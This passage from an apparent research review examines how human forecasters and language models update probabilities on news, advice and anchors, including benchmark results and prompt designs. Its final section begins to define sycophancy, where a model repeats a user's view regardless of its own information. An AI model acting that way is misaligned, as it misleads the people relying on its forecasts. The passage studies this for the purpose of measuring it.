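Atanasov and colleagues tested this by rescaling everyone's updates, from 30% smaller to 30% larger, and scoring the last forecast on each question. With updates 30% larger, a forecast sequence of 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 51%, 4%. Shrinking the updates made the average Brier score up to 4% worse. Making them 20% to 30% larger improved it by only about 0.3%.

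People who made small updates would have gained 0.7% from larger ones. The average gain was 0.3%, so people who made large updates would have gained little or nothing. Larger updates would have helped 65% of forecasters and smaller ones 25%, but a person's usual update size did not predict the right correction well enough to tailor one to each person. Choosing the right people mattered far more than correcting their updates. Small updaters' final forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.145 for large updaters.

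The paper's appendix applies the Augenblick-Rabin test, which compares a forecast's total movement with its initial uncertainty. By this test, the average forecaster moved too much. Excess movement was 0.074 per question for forecasters who made large updates and 0.006 for those who made small ones. Frequent updaters had less excess movement (0.024) than infrequent ones (0.044), so revising often did not in itself make forecasts unstable.

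The rescaling test thus points to slight under-updating, while the movement test points to over-updating. Both can be true of the same person if the first forecast was bad. Suppose someone starts at 90% when the evidence supports 30%, and later moves to 40%. The update was too small, since it needed to be 20% larger to reach 30%. But the expected total movement up to resolution is 0.47, far more than the uncertainty of 0.09 implied by a first forecast of 90%. The excess movement comes from the overconfident first forecast, so smaller updates would not fix it.

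The effect of training also suggests that better first forecasts come before smaller updates. The project randomly assigned about half of the volunteers to roughly one hour of training, which made them 8–10% more accurate. Trained volunteers changed their forecasts by an average of 19 points per update, compared with 22 for the others. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

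In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov explains that trainees learned to look up how often similar events had happened in the past (the base rate) and to average conflicting evidence, such as two polls with different leaders, instead of picking one. Nobody told them to make small updates. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the training's benefit, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%. That estimate is difficult to interpret because the experiment randomised the training but not the size of people's updates. Starting from a base rate improves the first forecast, which then needs less revision, and the calculation would count some of that improvement as a benefit of smaller updates.

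### The laboratory record

Psychologists had been studying revision in the laboratory since the 1960s, usually with simple games of chance. They mainly found under-updating, which they called conservatism. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. At that rate, the report on the treaty talks would move a forecast from 20% to between 24% and 30%, while Bayes' rule gives 43%. Edwards thought people understood each observation well enough but were bad at combining several.

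Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work on anchoring offers another explanation for updating too little: people adjust from a starting number but stop too soon. Irrelevant numbers also influenced estimates. Participants who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than those who saw a low one.

Other work found that people could be too confident as well as too cautious. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, summarise Griffin and Tversky's 1992 explanation, which is that people pay too much attention to how extreme the evidence is and too little to how statistically reliable it is. Suppose a coin is known to land on one side 60% of the time, and the question is which side. Three heads in three tosses looks striking and justifies a 77% probability that the coin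 favours heads. Twelve heads in twenty tosses looks weaker but justifies 84%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will give too much weight to one dramatic quotation and too little to a large, dull survey.

### How the informativeness of evidence reconciles these findings

Augenblick and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to differences in how informative the evidence is. In their main experiment, 500 people saw one card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated the probability that it came from each. The researchers changed the mix of suits to vary a card's likelihood ratio from about 1.02 to 20.

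Participants nearly always moved in the right direction. They treated the least informative cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the most informative as about two-thirds as informative. A simple curve fits the results:

perceived log likelihood ratio = 0.88 × (true log likelihood ratio)^0.76

The table applies the curve to a forecast that starts at 20%.

| True likelihood ratio | Correct new forecast | Forecast on the fitted curve |
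|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 43% | 39% |
| 20 | 83% | 65% |

The curve comes from a card experiment with two equally likely decks, but a second experiment with starting probabilities as low as 25% produced the same pattern. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can tell which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of how far it should move them, so they treat every piece of evidence as closer to average strength than it is. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic and in those with less practice at the task.

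The older experiments found conservatism because they used informative evidence. In 21 earlier papers, no single observation had a likelihood ratio below 1.5, and clear over-updating begins roughly below that level. Phillips and Edwards (1966) had already found, in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, that conservatism decreased as each observation became less informative.

Financial markets seemed to contradict the laboratory results because most daily news is weak evidence about events months away. Augenblick and colleagues examined about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, a US share index. The probabilities these prices implied moved too much when expiry was far off, but not in the last two weeks, when each day's news is more informative. Basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning also over-updated on a basket in the first quarter, but under-updated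 on one in the fourth.

However, the theory does not explain why a random number from a wheel of fortune influenced Tversky and Kahneman's participants. In the card experiment, participants could see when a card carried no information, and 96% of them correctly stayed at 50%. The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points. When they do not, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to stay too close to their prior.

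Whether people over-update or under-update also depends on the kind of question. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information under-updated when judging which hidden state had produced a signal, but over-updated when forecasting future outcomes. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note a similar divide between laboratory studies and surveys of economic forecasters, who over-update more at longer horizons. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which complex situations and noisy signals lead to over-updating. Most questions about world events have a long horizon, a complicated setting and weak daily news, so it is reasonable to first suspect over-updating on minor stories. When the news is decisive, it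 is more reasonable to suspect under-updating.

### Taking advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger showed in 2000 that people usually give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's, and later researchers have repeatedly found the same. Researchers usually measure this with the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves toward the adviser's estimate as a share of the gap between the two estimates. Someone who moves from 20% to 35% after hearing 70% gives the advice a weight of 30%. People likely favor their own estimate partly because they know the reasons behind it but not those behind the adviser's.

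If a forecaster's estimate and an adviser's estimate are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is 50%, which halves the expected squared error. A weight of 30% still cuts it by 42%, so giving good advice somewhat too little weight does little harm. The lower weight also limits the damage when the adviser knows nothing. Using the same weight for every adviser is a more serious mistake.

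In a 2009 study by Fildes, Goodwin and others, supply-chain experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, and large ones improved them. Atanasov and colleagues, who contrast this study with their own results, suggest that people understand their own past reasoning better than a model's, and that experts may make small changes partly to show that they are paying attention. A person who reviews an AI system's forecasts should therefore change them only for a specific reason, and then by as much as that reason justifies.

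### What carries over to an AI system

The habits that help skilled forecasters make a good first forecast are the easiest for AI systems to adopt. A system can look up the base rate before it reads the news, and it can average conflicting evidence instead of choosing a side. Unlike a person, it can also forecast the same question several times without remembering its earlier answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy on ForecastBench is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, and concludes that combining several forecasts is "not optional".

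In the tournament, frequent updaters also logged in more often, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, so update frequency partly reflected effort. It doesn't for an AI system that runs every morning, which updates whether or not its search finds anything new. The useful part of the human habit is regularly looking for new evidence. A developer can measure this in an AI system by counting how often a run finds a relevant fact that earlier runs missed.

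Update size is also a poor sign of skill in a system that forecasts from scratch each day. A superforecaster who moves from 20% to 23% has judged that yesterday's forecast was nearly right. A model with no memory of yesterday's forecast cannot make that judgement, and some of the change between its forecasts is random. If each forecast has a random error of five points, two runs on identical input will differ by 5.6 points on average, which is half the size of a superforecaster's average update.

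Instructing the model to make small updates would hide this variation without improving the forecasts. The instruction also requires showing the model its previous number. If that number came from a poor search, small updates will preserve the mistake. Superforecasters can trust their last forecast because they remember the reasons for it, so a system with memory should store its reasons as well as its number. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this within a single forecast by carrying a probability and a summary of the evidence from one search step to the next.

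The findings on people who re-enter the same forecast do not apply to AI models. People who did this often were less accurate, perhaps because they were defending an opinion or did not want to think further. A model may return 20% two days in a row because it found no news or because good and bad news cancelled out. It may also be rounding to the nearest ten, in which case its forecast will stay the same for days and then jump. Averaging several runs makes such jumps smaller.

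The human fault most worth testing for in a model is insensitivity to how informative the evidence is. The Llama model in the poker experiment described earlier had an extreme form of it. A developer can test for it by sorting past news into minor, moderate and decisive items before looking at the forecasts, then measuring the updates for each group separately. Changing the format of the answer may also help. Phillips and Edwards found that people came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave their answers as odds on a logarithmic scale, and a developer can easily try the same format on a model.

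## Giving the forecaster news

News makes most forecasting systems more accurate on average, but researchers disagree about whether models give it too much weight or too little. The two most direct experiments had opposite results, although both tested the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

### Evidence that models update too little

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) introduced EvolveCast, the benchmark that compares a model's forecast changes with the crowd's, in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one most similar to it. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

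The models forecast each question twice. The first prompt contained the question and the date it opened. The second contained the news item's date, title and headline, but not its full text. Yuan and colleagues compared the change between the two forecasts with the crowd's change over the same period. Their six models were small by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Three were ordinary instruction-following models, and the other three had further training to reason before answering.

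Each change counted as "up", "down" or "still". The models agreed with the crowd on 22% to 35% of the pairs, while random labels would agree on a third. The reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones. The typical gap between a model's change and the crowd's was 15 to 16 points, and all six models were further from the crowd after the news than before it.

The reasoning models did better when they were asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Agreement rose from 34% to 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 35% to 47% for the 7-billion one. Their probabilities evidently didn't reflect all the information they had about the direction. These two models strongly favoured "still" (no change), while the smallest model often answered "up" when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same.

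In another test, the models received every news item since the question opened, in date order. This lowered agreement from 35% to 32% for one of the two larger reasoning models and from 34% to 30% for the other. In the simpler up-down-still format, the 8-billion-parameter model's agreement fell from 49% to 44%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered "up" on 278 pairs where the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item.

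Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often update their forecasts in the right direction, but by much too little. Their results support this less firmly than the researchers suggest. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that Yuan and colleagues never directly compare the size of the models' changes with the size of the crowd's in their main text. They report the squared difference between the two, which is the same whether a model moves five points too little or five points too much.

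The difference in scales is another problem. The models answered with whole numbers from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible change was about ten points. The crowd could move by a single point, and any movement counted as "up" or "down". A model that correctly judged that a headline justified a two-point change could either leave its forecast unchanged, which counted as an error, or move it about five times too far.

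The human figure was not a plain probability either. The benchmark converts the crowd's probability *P* of the correct outcome into a confidence score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂ 2*P*))

The formula leaves a crowd probability of 50% unchanged but turns 80% into 66% and 100% into 73%. It therefore counts a rise from 50% to 80% as 16 points but an equal fall, from 50% to 20%, as 29. The formula also uses the outcome that occurred, whereas the models gave the probability of the event in the question. On questions that resolved no, one of the two figures must be reversed for the comparison to make sense.

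An even bigger problem is that the crowd's change covers the whole period from the day the question opened to the day of the news item, so it includes the crowd's response to everything in between. The model read only one headline, so a small update may have been right. The test that gave the models all the headlines is fairer in this respect, but they did no better on it. EvolveCast therefore gives good evidence that small models combine headlines badly, but only weak evidence that they update too little.

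### Evidence that models update too much

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, scored forecasts against outcomes instead of the crowd. They mainly study fabricated news but first ran their system on genuine articles. The test used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, and only 15% of the events had happened. The system searched 17.4 million news articles but used only those a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. The model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and each forecast used up to ten articles rated 4 or higher. The final forecast was the median of five runs.

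The average forecast can be compared with the share of events that happened, 15%. If the average is too high, the square of the excess is part of the Brier score. The table separates this part from the rest.

| Model and input | Average forecast | Brier score | Part due to the average being too high | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
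| Qwen2.5-7B with news, base-rate prompt and stricter filter | 39% | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Hermes-3-8B without news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes-3-8B with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

The news made Qwen's forecasts much worse, and nearly all of the decline in accuracy came from a general rise in its probabilities. A sound forecaster's updates average out to zero, but Qwen's average forecast rose by 16 points when it should have fallen, since it started at 33% and only 15% of the events happened. The articles did make Qwen slightly better at telling likelier events from less likely ones. Given one event that happened and one that did not, it gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72% of the time with news and 71% without. Still, a forecaster that answered 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than every row in the table.

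Lu and Zhang also report that the average forecast was 20% when the system found no relevant articles and 46% when it found three to five. These averages come from different questions, and events that nobody writes about may be less likely, so some of the gap could be justified. The rise from 33% to 49% is better evidence of over-updating because the questions were the same with and without news.

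A prompt that stressed base rates and told the model to discount speculative coverage brought the score down to 0.184, recovering about 70% of the loss. However, that version also required a relevance rating of 5 and used at most five articles, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement. The average forecast was still 24 points too high, and Qwen would have done better with no news.

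Some of the worst errors came from genuine coverage that made the wrong outcome seem more likely, such as reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence.

### Rumours, fresh headlines and the wrong MATS

Karkar and Chopra (2026) give examples of how this happens in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without ten news snippets published before each question was created.

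One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to making policy. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to reach that level, it answered yes with 65% confidence. The headlines described a possibility, but a yes required the tariff to be in force by the deadline. In another case, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 was unlikely to close above 6,050 on 13 June, then reversed its forecast after reading about "record highs" and analysts' higher targets. It gave a few days' headlines more weight than the index's usual behaviour.

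A third question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The model correctly answered yes until the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. It then answered no, because registration for the show opens months earlier. To prevent this error, the search should include the programme's full name, and the model should check that each article is about the right MATS. Telling the model to update less would be a poor remedy.

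Overall, news had little effect on how many questions the models got right. GPT-5 rose from 94 correct answers to 99, while Claude fell from 95 to 92, DeepSeek from 94 to 88 and GPT-4.1 from 99 to 94. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed to vary by subject, with gains in finance and losses in entertainment for most models, but each subject had only 25 questions.

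GPT-5's Brier score improved in five of the six subjects, though the paper's Brier scores should be read with some caution. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, the score would have been no worse than 0.34. The scoring may have treated some answers like "no, 85% confident" as an 85% chance of yes.

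### Overreaction to the latest figure

News is often a new number, such as last month's inflation rate. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested how GPT-4o forecasts from numbers alone. In each of 1,283 contests, they gave the model 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and had it rank them by how well they would do the following week. Its rankings gave the most weight to the latest returns and favored recent winners. But stocks that had just risen tended to fall back, so those it ranked higher tended to do worse.

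The pattern persisted when Chen and colleagues relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow, and even in simulated data where high values tended to be followed by low ones. They tried several prompts, including ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning or warned about bias. The most effective prompt reduced the fault by about 30% by having GPT-4o reflect on research into investors' expectations and then rewrite its own instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly when forecasting the US stock market.

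*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) measured how Qwen3-32B revised its forecasts of simulated series after each new value. When a forecaster overreacts, results tend to fall below its forecast after an upward revision and above it after a downward one. Qwen showed this pattern in all six kinds of series, most strongly where each shock faded quickly and the latest value was therefore least useful for predicting the next.

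Larger models may have less of this problem. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used a similar forecasting game and found that the forecasts of large, advanced models were close to correct, while smaller models made errors like people's. However, the recent models that Akke and colleagues tested overreacted to laboratory results, so accuracy on a simple simulated series does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

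### Fact or hearsay

A news summary can present a claim as established or as something a source said. Jhang tested whether models respond to the difference. Each item described an everyday scene and a hypothesis about it, then added a sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The main tests covered 15 combinations of model and settings, and the models included OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

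When the news was presented as fact ("you learned"), the models moved their probabilities an average of 16 to 29 points in the right direction. Presenting it as hearsay ("someone said") reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations, leaving 63% to 89% of it. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. The remaining two combinations, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, showed no clear difference.

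Whether that is too much depends on the speaker's reliability. In the treaty example, the forecast is 43% if the talks have been extended and 11% if they have not. Suppose an anonymous post claims an extension, and such posts are right 60% of the time. The forecast should then be

0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 11% = 30%

The post justifies raising the forecast by 10 points from the prior of 20%, less than half the 23 points that a confirmed extension would justify. Most of the models in the experiment discounted hearsay much less than this. But the everyday scenes gave no information about the speaker, and the dataset records only which direction each update should go, so Jhang makes no claim about how large the updates should be.

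Hearsay also made more forecasts move in the wrong direction, raising the share from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol. One item showed college football players and added that they were all ten years old. Stating their age as fact lowered a Gemma model's probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0%, while presenting it as hearsay raised the probability to 100%. There was good reason to reject the claim, but rejecting it should have left the forecast near 80%.

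Jhang also compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted probabilities and averaging them. The table shows the results for four models. Extreme answers are at most 5% or at least 95%, and movement is the average change in the right direction under the "you learned" wording.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
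|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |

Using five estimates made extreme answers rarer in all 15 combinations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. It also made two of the small models respond much less to new information, but weakened the two large models' responses little or not at all. For Qwen3-8B, using the highest-weighted estimate instead of the average brought the movement in its forecasts back up to 14 points.

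Small models also varied more between runs. Qwen3-8B's single estimates differed by an average of 9.6 points across repeats of the same prompt, compared with 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol. Averaging several runs therefore matters more with small models.

### Why the findings differ

Model size cannot explain why EvolveCast points to under-updating and the ForecastBench runs to over-updating, since both tested Qwen2.5-7B. In EvolveCast, the model read one headline, and its change in forecast was compared with the crowd's. In the ForecastBench runs, Lu and Zhang gave it summaries of up to ten articles and scored its forecasts against outcomes. A headline seldom shows whether a development is decisive or routine, which could explain some of the "still" answers. Neither experiment compared headlines with full articles, so this explanation is a guess.

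The share of events that happen in the test set also matters, because a balanced set can hide a model's general tendency to lean towards yes after reading about a topic. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, access to Reddit posts written before each question's forecast date. The posts improved the Brier scores of eight models, and Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. But nearly half of the 216 questions had resolved yes, because the researchers had balanced the outcomes. On such a set, a model's score barely worsens if its average forecast drifts up to 49%. The same drift would worsen the score much more in the larger pool of Polymarket questions from which the set was drawn, where 83% had resolved no.

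The researchers also selected questions for which the Reddit archive strongly supported the eventual outcome, so the result probably overstates how much an ordinary search would help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which EvolveCast also tested, was the only model that got worse. Its Brier score rose from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues suspect that its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

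The strength of the evidence best explains when news helps. Ye and colleagues grouped questions by how strong the retrieved evidence was. When it was strong, accuracy rose with retrieval from 71% to 87% for Gemma-3-27B and from 65% to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the search found no useful evidence, accuracy fell from 64% to 48% for Gemma and from 58% to 41% for Llama. These figures are approximate because the grouping varied between runs, but the losses are large.

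Questions about whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart show how weak evidence can make forecasts worse. Most songs never get there, and a model without retrieval usually gave a low probability and was right. With retrieval, the model found posts from fans excited about the release and treated them as evidence that the song would reach number one. People in the card experiments also gave weak evidence too much weight.

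Relevance also matters because a correct rule for updating helps a model little if the search misses the article that matters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, which was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer, and on only 26% to 33% when they did not. Some of the gap must come from easier questions, because journalists are more likely to mention an outcome they already expect.

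The direction of the news may also matter. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* mentions preliminary tests in which models updated more on articles that opposed their current view. It gives no figures, so this is only a reason to test supporting and opposing articles separately.

### Results from 2026 models

Current models gain more consistently from news. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with and without tools for searching material published before that date. All eight forecast better with the search tools. The Brier scores below are converted from the paper's Brier Index.

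| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Calibration improved for seven of the eight models, but it got worse for the small models in the ForecastBench runs. Models that read more pages also gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Kimi K3 gained the most and was among those that read the most. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained much less. But the models chose how much to read, so the correlation does not prove that making a model read more would help it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) found the same kind of gains in all 12 models it tested. For example, GPT-5.5 picked the right answer 58% of the time with research tools and 44% without them.

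Some forecasts still went wrong because of what the models read. Wang and colleagues averaged each question's Brier score across models and compared it with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Searching moved 41 questions from worse than 0.25 to better, and 11 from better to worse. Another 76 were worse than 0.25 with or without search.

In one of the misleading cases, several models trusted a specific launch date circulating on social media over a newer official statement. In another, every published box-office forecast overestimated a film's opening, and the models treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes. In a third, which resembled the MATS case, models applied one coin's production schedule to a question about another coin. Searching made forecasts worse on 11 questions, seven of them about finance. On geopolitical questions, searching helped little or did harm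 on average, perhaps because much of the coverage was commentary and rival predictions.

These results are a good reason to give current models access to news. They do not show that the models weigh each article correctly, because both benchmarks score only the final forecast, not the size of each update. A model can overreact to a rumour and still forecast better than it would have without news if the same search finds a central bank's latest guidance.

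### Choosing and presenting the articles

The right number of articles depends on the model. For models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, a strict relevance filter and a limit of about five articles are a sensible starting point. The better-scoring version of Qwen2.5-7B used these settings, and similar models got worse when given the accumulated headlines in EvolveCast. The 2026 results give no reason to set such a low limit for the strongest models. A developer can test for the right number by running the same resolved questions with 0, 1, 5 and 15 articles and comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. If the average moves away from that share as the number of articles increases, the model is reacting to the amount of coverage.

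The system should also be able to give the model no articles. If none pass the relevance filter, lowering the threshold to fill the slots is likely to add fan talk and speculation. When there is a decisive article, the model needs a summary of the full text, because the headline may not show whether a decision has been made or only discussed.

Limiting the number of articles is not enough to handle repeated stories. In the treaty example, a model that treats five copies of the report as independent evidence reaches 98% instead of 43%. The system should group articles that report the same event from the same original source, and show each group as one entry with the date of the first report. A later correction or official confirmation should remain a separate entry because it contains new information.

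Another method is to make a separate forecast from each article, add one made without any articles, and take the median. In the attack-free runs, this improved Qwen2.5-7B's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Copies of the same article don't inflate the forecast, because five forecasts of 43% still have a median of 43%. But the method also fails to combine independent evidence. Two unrelated developments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, justify a forecast of 69%, while the separate forecasts would both be 43%. The method therefore works better when coverage is repetitive than when several sources each add evidence, and it needs an extra model run for every article.

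The base rate should come before the news. The prompt can name the type of event, the number of past cases and how often the event happened, then ask for a first forecast before showing any articles. None of the experiments above tested this order. It gives the developer a saved first forecast from which to measure each update. The model may anchor on a badly chosen base rate, so it should also explain why the past cases are comparable. The prompt should not present the base rate again after the articles as a further argument, since that would count it twice.

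If no close comparison exists, the share of the platform's past questions in which the event happened is a better starting point than 50%. In the two large samples of platform questions described here, that share was only 15% to 17%. It is a poor guide when a question asks whether a scheduled statistic will pass a threshold near its expected value, because the chance may then be close to even. It also becomes irrelevant once the outcome is known, so after Billboard has published the chart, the fact that most songs miss number one should no longer affect the forecast.

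Each entry should carry its date and state whether the claim is official, confirmed by other reporting or still a rumour. The hearsay experiment suggests that such labels will reduce the effect of weak claims only modestly, so the model should also estimate how likely a rumour is to be true before it updates. It can then answer two factual questions about every article: whether it concerns the same person, product or event as the forecasting question, and whether it reports something that meets the resolution criteria or only something that might lead to that. Answering the first question would have revealed the mistake about the trucking show, and answering the second would have revealed the one about the tariff headlines.

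## Handling a probability suggested by the user

A user who writes "I'd say 70%" gives the model a number but no evidence to check. The weight on advice, described earlier for human forecasters, also measures how far such a number moves a forecasting system:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (suggested − initial)

If the system starts at 30%, the user suggests 70% and the final answer is 50%, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the system adopted it.

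The suggestion must be far from the initial forecast for the measured weight to be reliable. If each forecast has a random error of five points and the suggestion is ten points away, chance alone typically changes the weight by about 0.7. With a gap of 40 points and each forecast averaged over five runs, chance typically changes it by only about 0.08. For very low or very high probabilities, log odds are a better scale than percentage points. Suppose a system at 2% is given a suggestion of 50% and moves to 10%. The weight is only 0.17 in percentage points but 0.44 in log odds, because the odds have risen more than fivefold.

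### Why no single weight is right

A random number deserves no weight, and a well-informed expert's estimate may deserve most of it. If the system's errors and the user's are independent, the best weight depends on their typical sizes, *S* for the system and *U* for the user:

best weight = *S*² / (*S*² + *U*²)

Suppose the system is typically 10 points away from the best forecast anyone could make. It should give a weight of 0.8 to a probability suggested by an official who attends the treaty talks and is typically 5 points away, and a weight of 0.1 to one suggested by a casual reader who is typically 30 points away.

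If the user and the system have read the same news, they share some errors, and the formula gives the weaker forecaster too much weight. A user with a typical error of 20 points should get a weight of 0.2 if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero.

### Anchoring experiments on earlier models

Experimenters usually put a number in one version of a question and compare the answers with those to another version. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had models play managers dividing up a budget. One version asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than, say, 87%, and then how much to allocate. The control version asked only how much to allocate.

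Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used 62 questions from a game in which players predict everyday quantities such as temperatures and share prices. Each model answered every question 30 times in each of three versions. All versions included a background fact, and two of them added either a low or a high number. The size of the effect is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer after high number − median answer after low number) / (high number − low number)

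If a model gives the low and high numbers the same weight, the index equals its weight on advice. The index averaged about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions. Some of that movement was justified, because many of the added numbers were informative. For example, the numbers added to a question about Tesla's share price the following Tuesday were the previous Tuesday's low and high.

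The effect was strongest on 12 questions where the added number was another player's prediction, which the researchers treated as an expert's opinion. They tried several remedies on these questions. The table shows the difference between the average answers given after each of the two predictions, as a share of the difference between the predictions.

| Instruction to the model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
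|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of these remedies helped, but showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked on the eight questions where one prediction was above its original answer and the other was below. When asked for the temperature in Ottawa without a prediction, GPT-4 answered 68°F. Seeing only a prediction of 60°F or 76°F moved its answer almost all the way to that number, but when it saw both, it answered 68.5°F. On the other four questions, GPT-4's answers stayed well away from the original ones. A user normally suggests only one number, so a developer would have to invent a second, and its value would largely determine the result.

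### Tests on newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether newer models distinguish a meaningless number from an informative one. The study used 50 questions about factual quantities. The prompts included numbers that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 and attributed them either to a random-number generator or to a reliable reference source.

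Random numbers had little effect on gpt-6.1-sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The small model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, meaning its forecasts followed the random numbers almost completely. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20, so this format doesn't help every model.

The good result for gpt-6.1-sol may not carry over to forecasting. It could already recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped it from the formal anchoring tests, and a model that can recall an answer does not need an anchor to estimate it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate, while confidently wrong models can resist them. Nobody knows the answer to a real forecasting question in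 advance, so tests on known facts probably overstate how well models would resist anchors when forecasting.

Another of Jhang's experiments is closer to forecasting because it asked the models for the probability that one of two options would be better for a person facing an everyday decision. Randomly labelling an option as the current choice or the default had no confirmed effect. Advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances changed the probability by at least five points in all six set-ups. The models therefore responded more to informed advice than to an arbitrary label, but the experiment did not establish how much weight the advice deserved.

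*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six smaller open models, with large differences between them. Jhang also cites an 11-model comparison by Huang and colleagues that found larger models and reasoning models less susceptible to anchoring. A developer who replaces a large model with a smaller one should therefore repeat the anchoring tests.

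### Agreement with the user

Anchoring is a response to a number regardless of its source, while sycophancy is agreement with a view because a particular person holds it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines a sycophantic answer as one that repeats the user's view regardless of the model's own information, and assumes that a model gives such answers some fraction of the time.

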